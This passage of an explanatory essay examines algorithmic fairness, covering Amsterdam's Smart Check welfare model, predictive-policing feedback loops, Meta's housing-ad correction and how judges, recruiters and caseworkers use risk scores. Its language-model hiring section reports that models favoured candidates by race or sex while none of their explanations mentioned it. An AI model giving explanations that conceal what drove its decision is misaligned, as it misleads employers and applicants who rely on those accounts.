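Only the relational response removes the mathematical conflict. If better schooling and housing lowered the higher-rate group's base rate from 50% to 20%, the tool in the worked example would have a false positive rate of 5% in both groups. If a court instead offered flagged defendants support, the false positive rates would still be 20% and 5%, but a false positive would mean an unnecessary offer of help rather than a stay in jail. Green partly concedes this when he writes that the impossibility would then not arise "or, at least, would not be so concerning".

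Support is often scarce, however, and organisations then have to choose between measures of fairness. A programme with 100 places has to decide whether it is worse to give places to people who don't need them or to overlook people who do, and whether either mistake may fall more often on one group. The hospital that used the health-risk score was handing out help, and the distribution of its mistakes still mattered a great deal. Green's advice is worth following in a courtroom because it makes the choice less dangerous there, but many organisations can't avoid the choice.

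### Which measure people prefer

If mathematics cannot settle what counts as fair, the people affected by the decisions might be able to. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) individually asked people with no expertise in AI to judge a model that rated 1,000 loan applicants. The participants picked the attributes that mattered to them, a fairness measure for each, and the largest gap they would accept. The analysis covers 26 people.

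None of the participants chose equal selection rates, one of the measures that experts use most. The most popular choice, with 31 of 128 selections, was counterfactual fairness, which tests whether an applicant would get the same answer if only the attribute in question were different. Measures that participants made up themselves, mostly by combining existing ones, came second with 28. Twenty of the 26 used different measures for different attributes. Participants also cared about attributes that the law does not protect, and fifteen wanted to check for unfairness towards people without a registered telephone.

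For foreign workers, those who wanted both kinds of error to be equal accepted an average gap of only 3.2%, compared with the 10% that developers commonly allow. This is a problem for Bell and colleagues' solution, which works best when people tolerate larger gaps.

Luo and colleagues interviewed 30 people but left out four who thought a fair model was simply one that used the right facts to judge whether someone could repay. That view is close to Corbett-Davies and Goel's position in the COMPAS dispute, so the results understate support for it.

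A much larger study found less interest in fairness measures. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, asked 837 American crowdworkers to choose the better of two imaginary hiring models, twenty times each. From the answers they estimated how much weight each person gave to seven measures, and sorted people with similar weights into five clusters. The two largest clusters, with 89% of participants, had no marked preference about any fairness measure. They differed over ordinary accuracy, with one favouring precision and the other favouring the correct rejection of unsuitable candidates.

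The other 92 people disagreed. People in one cluster wanted suitable Black and White candidates to have equal chances and gave little weight to equal selection rates. Those in another had nearly the opposite priorities, and those in a third gave little weight to either kind of equality among suitable candidates or to accepting highly skilled ones. The clusters were small, with 41, 22 and 29 members, and the sample was unusual, since 89% were White and 94.8% said they had helped develop a machine-learning model. Participants saw only ten applicants at a time, and the two models differed on just two of them, so a person who cared about racial disparities would have had little evidence on which to judge them. I would not conclude from these results that most people are indifferent to fairness.

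Both studies did find little support for equal selection rates, although neither tested people whom a real system had judged. Preferences also seem to depend on the stakes. Yokota and Nakao cite earlier research in which people prioritised accuracy over fairness more strongly when a model predicted cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu symptoms.

In *EARN Fairness* (Luo and colleagues, 2024), 18 people without AI expertise considered how to measure fairness in loan decisions, first alone and then in groups. They had no shared favourite measure at the start. Some wanted to compare only applicants with good qualifications, while others objected that "all the people are important". The groups reached agreement by combining several measures. But people may agree on a combination that no model can satisfy, and they can't be expected to know this. One participant even assumed that satisfying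 one measure would also satisfy another. A bank that consults its customers should therefore use its base rates to work out which combinations are possible, and explain the trade-offs of each, before asking them to choose.

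## Does a corrected model stay fair in use?

Once an organisation has chosen a fairness measure, its engineers can adjust a model until it meets that measure on stored records. The people it is used to assess next year will not be in those records. In Amsterdam, journalists could follow a welfare model from its biased first version, through its correction, to its use on real applicants, because the city gave them its code and ran their tests on personal data that it could not legally share.

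### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The model, Smart Check, screened welfare applications and predicted which were "investigation worthy", meaning that they probably contained errors an investigator should look into. Caseworkers had previously chosen which applications to investigate, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon people to city hall and visit their homes, so a needless investigation harms applicants even if they eventually get the benefit. Officials hoped that the model would flag fewer people, be right more often, and show less bias than the caseworkers.

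Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the published methodology of an investigative newsroom, describes the model's 15 inputs, which included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to the investigations department. One official there checked the flag, another investigated and a third made the decision, according to the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of algorithms.

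The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. By another measure, the share of flags that were wrong, the model was biased against Dutch applicants, at 39.6% compared with 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants. The city rejected that measure because it considered it a measure of the model's efficiency.

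In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and found that, unlike the model, they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Its data scientists then reweighted the training records by nationality, and most of the gap between nationalities disappeared.

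The city had meanwhile consulted the Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates who represent the people the model would screen. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by Lighthouse and two other news organisations, describes three meetings, after which the city cut the number of inputs and removed age from them. The council still wanted the project stopped. In March 2022 it wrote that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and that screening everyone was disproportionate. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the model, and the city went ahead.

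### The live pilot

In mid-2023 Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, this time with consequences for the people it flagged. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Men |
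| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The city had reweighted the model to correct only for nationality. In testing, the reweighted model still wrongly flagged more men than women, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged more women. An overcorrection for nationality might explain the result for Dutch applicants, but it does not readily explain this reversal. Something else had changed between the test and the pilot, or chance played a part.

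The model also failed at its main task. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs, although internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the bias of the two on the same applications. The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when it ran the journalists' tests.

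Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the team could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others wanted about another year of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later explained that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

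### Rival lessons

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping it was also a choice, since it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than officials. A month before the announcement, the city's executive had made a similar point in the City of Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the local audit office about algorithms in general. It wrote that well-designed algorithms can reduce bias and that human bias is at least as hard to detect.

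Berkers is right that ending the pilot corrected nothing. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned before the pilot that equal results by nationality could hide unequal results for groups such as migrant women. He mainly objected to a city using data on past behaviour to judge what its residents will do. He suggested building a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and added that the council had always said so. She wanted the city to deal with the cost of living and its distrust of claimants instead. A fair result in the pilot would not have satisfied either of them.

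Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, thought that the city had followed many protocols, but its politicians had never decided what kind of profiling they considered justified. They heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, concluded that the city had perhaps begun with too complicated a system and would not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

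### Why a correction may not carry over

Nobody has established exactly why the bias in Amsterdam reversed, but there are several plausible reasons.

A change in who applies can create a gap between groups even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, and a model wrongly flags 20% of the people in each group who don't warrant investigation. In testing, 40 people in each group warrant investigation, so the model wrongly flags 12 of the other 60. A year later, only 10 of the 100 applicants in the second group warrant investigation, so the model wrongly flags 18 of the other 90. By Amsterdam's measure, the model has become 50% harsher on that group, although its false positive rate is still 20% in both groups.

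Chance can look like bias in a small test. If a model assessed 800 men and 800 women, and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. A fair model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If wrong flags were three times as common, a fair model would very rarely produce a gap of 22% or more. A percentage difference between groups is therefore hard to interpret without the counts behind it. This also applies to the earlier test in which the correction seemed to work.

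The labels also came from 3,400 cases that the city had already chosen to investigate, and more than half were labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of the welfare population. If the scores were accurate on data split evenly between the two labels, a case scoring 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of warranting investigation in a population where 7% of cases did. The mismatch between the training data and the population probably explains why the model flagged too many people, which a higher cutoff could have fixed, but it doesn't explain why the errors moved from one group to another. The city also admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgement, so investigators' prejudices could have entered both the training data and the later checks of whether a flag was right.

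Correcting for one attribute can also shift errors onto people who share a different one. Smart Check had no input for nationality, so flagging fewer non-Western applicants meant giving less weight to inputs that correlate with nationality and more to others. Some of those were presumably more common among parents. Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened the gap. The city had not checked for this. It could have added parenthood to its tests, but it would still have had to identify every other group that mattered.

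### When predictions produce the next data

If Amsterdam had kept Smart Check, it would probably have trained the next version on data about people this one had flagged. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how such a feedback loop affects software that sends police where past records show the most crime.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either. One district, Northside, happens to have more recorded crimes, and the software divides the next 1,000 visits between the districts in proportion to those records.

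| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes on file | 60 | 40 |
| Visits | 600 | 400 |
| New crimes found | 60 | 40 |
| Crimes on file afterwards | 120 | 80 |

The new data seem to confirm that Northside has 60% of the crime, but they only reflect where the officers went. Collecting more data of this kind will not reliably correct the mistake. Ensign and colleagues modelled the process as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. The colour of the ball drawn determines which district the officer visits, and if the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added. When the districts have equal crime, the long-run split between them depends partly on luck and partly on the starting records.

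A small real difference leads to a worse outcome. If n is the number of crimes on file for a district and λ is the chance of finding a crime on a visit, the probability that the next new record comes from district A is

n(A)λ(A) / [n(A)λ(A) + n(B)λ(B)].

The model counts past recorded incidents again each time it assigns patrols, so a district's lead in recorded crime keeps growing. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second should get about 52% of the patrols, but in the model it eventually gets all of them. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, that had 609 and 379 past incidents on file. Based on estimates of drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the simulated system ended up sending all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove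 it.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes officers find in each district, in proportion to how often they visit. Northside gets 60% of the visits, so the software ignores 60% of the 60 crimes found there and keeps 24. It ignores 40% of Southside's 40 crimes and also keeps 24. In the Oakland simulations, this brought the patrols close to the right split. Engineers can therefore correct a feedback loop if someone records where the officers went. But the calculation assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues doubt that it would always work otherwise. For example, officers who search people more aggressively in one district would still skew the data.

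A welfare office could also avoid the loop by investigating some applicants at random. Until 2007 Amsterdam sent investigators to every applicant's home, which would have produced records of people nobody suspected. But random investigations intrude on people whom officials have no reason to suspect, which the Participation Council is unlikely to have welcomed.

### Language models with a realistic prompt

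A correction to a language model can fail when the prompt changes. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical except for signs of race or sex. They added one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder of discrimination law. In simple tests, these instructions brought the gaps between groups close to zero.

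They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2% to 11%. Three leading commercial models of the time developed gaps of 6% to 9% when the prompt described Meta. Asking them to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they came back when the prompt limited the models to accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Removing Meta's language about diversity made little difference.

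An employer who read the models' explanations would not have noticed the bias. For one model, the researchers examined 63 CVs on which the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of the explanations mentioned either.

The researchers instead edited the model's internal activity. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it recalculates layer by layer. The researchers averaged these numbers separately for prompts about White candidates and prompts about Black candidates. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that tracks race. If White candidates average 4 along this direction and Black candidates 2, the edit sets every value along it to 3 and changes nothing else. The researchers did the same for sex, and applied both edits at every layer and to every piece of text.

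In the four open models the researchers edited, the remaining gap was usually under 1% and always under 2.5%. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, although they had calculated the directions from a separate set of invented scenarios. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

Both sides of the argument about technical fixes can use these results. The anti-bias instructions passed the usual tests but failed because of a paragraph from a careers page, which supports the warning by Selbst and colleagues about moving a tool to a new setting. But a better technical fix, editing the model's internals, solved most of the problem without any change to the employer or its recruiters. Employers who rent a commercial model usually can't make this edit themselves, so they would depend on the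 vendor. The edit has also passed only the tests its inventors devised, which had no detailed job descriptions and covered only two races and two sexes. No employer used the edited models to hire anyone.

### A correction that lasted

Public cases cannot show how often corrections last, because most organisations publish neither their successes nor their failures. The best-documented success is Meta's system for housing adverts. In 2022 the US Justice Department alleged that the algorithms that determined which Facebook users saw these adverts relied partly on protected characteristics. Under a settlement, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an advert with the people eligible to see it. If, among eligible users, women account for 50% of views across all adverts but 60% of views of one housing advert, the gap is 10 percentage points. The system then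 adjusts Meta's automatic bids for showing that advert to particular users, and keeps measuring the gap while the advert runs.

*VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by Guidehouse, the reviewer required by the settlement, found that 83.8% of housing adverts with at least 300 views were within 10 points by estimated race between May and August 2024. The target was 80.1%. Guidehouse had found 81.3% for a period that began the previous September. The correction therefore held for about a year, probably because it responds to each new audience, whereas Amsterdam reweighted its data once and relied on later applicants resembling earlier ones.

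Guidehouse relied on totals that Meta supplied. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside. They bought pairs of identical adverts and declared only one of each pair as housing, which switched the correction on. In all 18 comparisons by race, the gap between the eligible and actual audiences was above 10 points without the correction and below 10 with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the corrected adverts, which makes the correction look somewhat more effective than it was. But the raw shares, which don't depend on that estimate, also showed a clear change for one hair-product advert. The researchers aimed it at equal numbers of Black and White people, and Black users made up 60% to 65% of its audience without the correction and about 43% with it.

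On average, the corrected adverts reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advert, both groups saw it less. Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, but when Imana and colleagues declared the same advert under those categories, its audience was still 55% to 60% Black. That test used a single advert, so it is only weak evidence that the correction works best where a court has set targets.

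The settlement's measure also leaves room for unfairness. It counts views, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. It gives a small advert the same weight as one with a million views, so Meta could meet the target while leaving its largest campaigns uncorrected.

The Justice Department's web page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, was last updated in January 2025 and lists no compliance report later than December 2024. The department says court oversight was due to run only until June 27, 2026, so the published figures do not show whether the correction has lasted beyond the oversight. Neither Guidehouse nor Imana and colleagues followed users beyond the advert to see whether the correction changed who found a home.

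## Do people who decide with a system correct its bias?

Meta's system adjusts the audience of a housing advert automatically, but most organisations rely on human oversight instead. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green describes how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them.

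Being able to overrule a score helps only if people do it in the right cases, and they can go wrong in two ways. **Automation bias** is relying too much on automated advice when other information should also count. A recruiter who does this passes on whatever bias the software has. **Selective override** is following the advice for some groups but not others, as the officials did in the earlier benefits office example. A judge who does this can turn a fair score into unfair decisions. Telling people to overrule the software more often might fix automation bias but make selective override worse.

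### Choosing candidates on biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested 528 people in the United States, recruited through the paid-research site Prolific. In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview. All the candidates were men. Two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant. Other volunteers had rated these four men's work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, included to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student union, signalled race.

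Everyone did the first scenario without advice. In the next three, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. Severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased recommendations favoured either White candidates or the other group about three-quarters of the time. Three real language models had preferred White candidates roughly that often. Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to take more from one group than the other, so the researchers counted how often White candidates were the majority.

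| Advice | Mostly White picks, high-status jobs | Mostly White picks, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Estimates from a statistical model of 1,526 scenarios showed that participants had no significant preference for either group when they received no advice or neutral advice. When the software's advice was biased, they largely copied it, whichever group it favoured. When the bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from the software's.

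The 90% is how often White candidates made up the majority of the three picks, not their share of interviews. In 100 such scenarios, participants would invite about 190 of the 200 qualified White candidates and 110 of the 200 other qualified candidates. The selection rates would be 95% for White candidates and 55% for the others, a ratio of 58%, well below the four-fifths mark.

Participants had nothing to lose by following the software's recommendations. The four qualified candidates were designed to be equally good, so the recommendation was an easy way to choose between them, and nobody got or lost a job. Many participants were also not very careful. The researchers excluded 15% of the original scenarios because someone had picked the unqualified candidate. They excluded another 429 because of an error in the recommendations. The study is strong evidence that biased advice can sway hurried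 people who have no other reason to prefer one candidate, but weaker evidence that it would sway a recruiter who has to work with the person hired.

A five-minute exercise might help, though the evidence is thin. Before seeing any CVs, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measured how readily they connected race with social status. Employers use such tests in courses on unconscious bias. Participants who took the test first chose candidates who went against the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, up to 13% more often. But none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant. Participants' test scores also did not predict their choices, so if the effect is real, it may come from being reminded of stereotypes shortly before choosing.

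An older experiment used a task with right and wrong answers. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, showed online workers eight real biographies and asked them to pick out, for example, the four surgeons from four other physicians. Participants worked alone or with one of two models, a simple one that counted words and a neural network. The data are from 2019, and both are primitive by today's standards. Both models made people more accurate. Working alone, participants recognised male surgeons 6 percentage points more often than female surgeons, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was 16 points with the word-counting model, the same as the model's own gap, and 3 points with the neural network.

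Participants saw the same screen with either model and did not know which one they had. They went along with 70% to 81% of the word-counting model's mistakes, depending on the occupation, but only 50% to 66% of the neural network's. Peng and colleagues suspect that people found the simpler model's choices easier to understand. If so, people may find it harder to resist wrong advice when it seems reasonable, and an employer could not predict how biased its decisions would be from the model's bias alone.

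### Recruiters at Jobindex

Professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, seem to have done better. They search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months.

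The ratio for each way of recruiting is the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted, divided by the same share for men. A ratio of 0.8 means that if the database held equal numbers of women and men, recruiters would contact 80 women for every 100 men.

| Candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Ranked highest by the software, for all jobs | 0.699 |
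| Contacted by recruiters who used the recommendations | 0.854 |
| – of these, picked from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

The second row shows what would have happened if Jobindex had contacted the software's top candidates automatically. This selection was the least balanced, possibly because the software had learned from data from a time when recruiters could see names and photographs. Recruiters who used the software's list contacted a more balanced selection from it, and then found proportionately more women in their own searches. The ratio rose as they looked more closely, from 0.734 among the candidates they saw to 0.783 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 among those they contacted. Candidates on more balanced lists were no less likely to reply positively.

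Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender, so it is unclear whether recruiters noticed the software's bias and corrected it. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have wanted diverse lists, consciously or not, but this would be hard to achieve without knowing which candidates were women. Recruiters might have guessed gender from work histories. They might also have chosen more women without trying to, by judging candidates on relevant facts that the software handled badly. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw race on every CV, so the two studies test rather different things.

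The advantage of combining people and software is also less certain than it looks. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how hard the job seemed and its industry. The ratio ranged from 0.37 for jobs in telecommunications to 3.19 for those in hairdressing and personal care. If recruiters used the list more often for jobs that suit more of the women in the database, the combination would look fairer even if the list had no effect on recruiters' decisions.

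The software's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 for jobs where recruiters used its list and 0.699 for all jobs together, so the ratio for jobs where recruiters skipped the list must have been roughly 0.68. Because the software was the same throughout, the two sets of jobs probably differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter made a choice. Much of the combination's 0.041 lead over recruiters working alone could therefore come from differences between the jobs. The combination's improvement on the software's own list is larger and harder to explain that way.

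Even that improvement is an improvement in balance, which may not be the same as fairness. Kaya and Bogers compared the people contacted with everyone in the database, qualified or not. Jobindex also does not know whom the employers hired.

### Deciding which families to investigate

Child-protection agencies are a harder test because workers may have only minutes to decide and a mistake either way can be terrible. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who receive reports of possible abuse or neglect see a score that estimates the child's risk, then decide whether to send an investigator. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that these workers had reduced the tool's racial disparity. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the whole analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*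 (2022).

The corrected figures cover reports from 2016 to 2018 in which workers had a choice about whether to investigate. If the county had investigated every child whom the tool rated as high risk, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of White children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The original analysis had put the two gaps at 20 and 9 points. Workers also investigated fewer children overall, which tends to shrink a gap in points, but the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate fell too, from 1.36 to 1.16.

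The same data show that before the tool arrived, workers investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of White children, a gap of 7.8 points. Their decisions hardly changed afterwards. It is fair to say that they kept the tool's disparity out of their decisions, but there is little sign that the tool helped them reduce their own disparity.

It is also unclear whether the workers' decisions were better. The first analysis found the tool alone 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but the corrected analysis found it 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now decline to say which is more accurate. They point out that the tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care, which an investigation can cause, and that workers are not trying to predict this.

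De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined whether child-welfare workers overrode a tool selectively during a period when a fault made some of its scores wrong. They did not find that workers followed the tool more readily for one racial group than another in a way that would have added to existing injustice.

A randomised trial in Colorado supports oversight more strongly. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a county where teams of about five social workers meet each morning to decide which reports to investigate. The teams could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting whether a child would enter foster care within two years, but only for about half of the families, chosen at random. The trial included 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, and the researchers followed them through hospital records, which neither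 the tool nor the workers had used.

Children in the group with scores later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. Visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. This reduction was narrowly short of statistical significance by the usual standard, but the reduction in a combined index of harm was significant. Teams investigated no more families than before, so the benefit seems to have come from better choices about which families to investigate.

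Children with high scores were about as likely to be investigated as children with low ones, whether or not the team saw the score, so the teams were not choosing by following it. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation. In the teams' notes, references to family structure became 4.1 percentage points more common, and words that distinguish past from present 4.3 points more common. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

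The results on race are promising but uncertain. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. But only 170 children in the sample were Black, and one of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The estimates also suggest that differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by half or more, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but this came from a problem with a software command.

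Grimon and Mills also simulated what would have happened if the county had investigated only the children with the highest scores. It would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own, with no clear improvement in children's health. In this county, workers and software together did better than either would probably have done alone.

### Judges and risk scores

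Judges seem more prone to ignoring the software than to automation bias. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on criminal courts and finds that judges often override scores, which have at most modest effects on whom they detain. The first randomised trial in a court covered 1,891 cases but only one judge, as Grimon and Mills note, so results might differ in other courts. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time, but showing the recommendation made no significant difference to the rate of mistakes, overall or by race.

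How judges use their discretion matters more than how often they use it. The economist Alex Albright found that lenient bail recommendations widened the gap between Black and White defendants with identical risk scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) summarises evidence of this from Kentucky, which had introduced a risk score to reform bail. Judges there disregarded lenient recommendations more often when the defendant was Black. The reform increased racial disparity without increasing the number of people released.

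When judges in Virginia overrode a risk score, they did some good and some harm. The state introduced the score in 2003 to help judges find convicted people who could safely avoid prison. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, judges changed their sentences in response to the score but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways, and its use did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. The score rated young people as risky, but judges were often more lenient with them than it recommended, perhaps because they thought young people were less to blame. Judges were also harsher towards Black defendants than the recommendations implied.

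Strict obedience to the system would also have had drawbacks. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young defendants would have received relatively longer sentences. A court that forbade overrides to stop the racial pattern would also lose judges' leniency towards young defendants. It would be better to find out which overrides have good reasons, although a judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

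### What separates these cases

The studies differ in many ways, and none varied one condition while holding the others constant. Still, some of the differences could plausibly explain why people corrected bias in some studies and copied or added to it in others.

Independent information probably matters most. Wilson and colleagues' participants had only four equally good CVs to weigh against the recommendation. The Colorado teams knew what the caller had just reported, which the designers had deliberately left out of the score. Grimon and Mills think this reminded workers that their own judgement was needed. But extra information can also mislead people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, apparently by paying attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with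 an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

Time probably helps people use what they know. Participants in the CV experiment had less than a minute for each candidate. At Jobindex, the group that recruiters had examined most closely was the most balanced. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the ratios varied from month to month because recruiters had less time in busy periods, but they did not test this directly.

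People also have to be able to see the bias. In the CV experiment, some participants said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them. Their choices moved by only 4 percentage points on average when severe bias followed familiar stereotypes, but by 49 points, about as much as anyone's, when it went against them. Perhaps they recognised the stereotypical bias as prejudice and missed the other kind. Most real bias is harder to spot than either, because it appears only when many decisions are counted together.

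The effect of accountability depends on what people have to answer for. The Colorado teams had to agree unanimously, with a supervisor present and someone taking notes. Larger teams seemed to reduce some disparities more, though the county did not assign team sizes at random. Judges face different pressures. Albright argues that recommendations change judges' incentives as well as informing them, presumably because releasing someone is safer for a judge when an official tool has advised it. If judges feel less protected when the defendant is Black, holding them responsible for every crime by a released defendant could make selective override worse.

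In the CV experiment, neither previous hiring experience nor familiarity with AI noticeably protected people against the system's bias. Workers in Colorado practised on specific examples where the score should not decide the matter, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a child with no recorded history, which state law requires them to investigate regardless of the score. This training seems more useful than a warning that algorithms can be biased, because it teaches people what this particular tool does not take into account.

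### Rules that rely on human review

A rule that a person must review each decision is easy to satisfy and guarantees little. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, so most employers already comply in some form. The insurer's recruiter, who sees a red mark and the words "high risk", would also comply. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, conclude that human-in-the-loop rules do not deal with biased advice that changes what the human thinks. They don't want to remove people from the process, and the child-protection studies support that position.

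A better rule would require that reviewers have enough time, relevant information that the software lacks, and an explanation of what the score leaves out. It would also require the organisation to compare its final decisions between groups and to record overrides in each direction separately. In Virginia, a single count of how often judges departed from the advice would have combined leniency towards young defendants with severity towards Black defendants.

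Organisations also need to know what would have happened without the software, or without the reviewer. The Colorado county found out by withholding the score at random, and Jobindex could do the same with its recommendations instead of leaving the choice to recruiters. Random withholding is easiest to defend when an organisation first buys a tool, because usually nobody yet knows whether it helps. Removing the reviewer at random would be much harder to justify, and in child protection it would have been illegal. A child protection agency can at least compare its workers' decisions with what the tool would have done, as Stapleton and colleagues did.

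It is still unsafe to buy a biased tool and rely on staff to correct it. People in the CV experiment passed on nearly all of a moderate bias that they had not shown before, and Jobindex's recruiters removed only part of the imbalance in their list. Even a corrected tool can lead to biased decisions if a judge follows it for some defendants and ignores it for others. An organisation therefore has to test the software before anyone uses it, and then test the decisions people make with it. A small employer may make too few decisions in a year to tell bias from chance, and would then have to pool its results with those of the vendor's other customers.

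## Does biased information change what people believe?

Recruiters who copied a biased shortlist were making an immediate decision, and their own opinions may not have changed. People often see search results, pictures and chatbot answers without having to decide anything, so much of the harm these can cause depends on whether people come to believe them.

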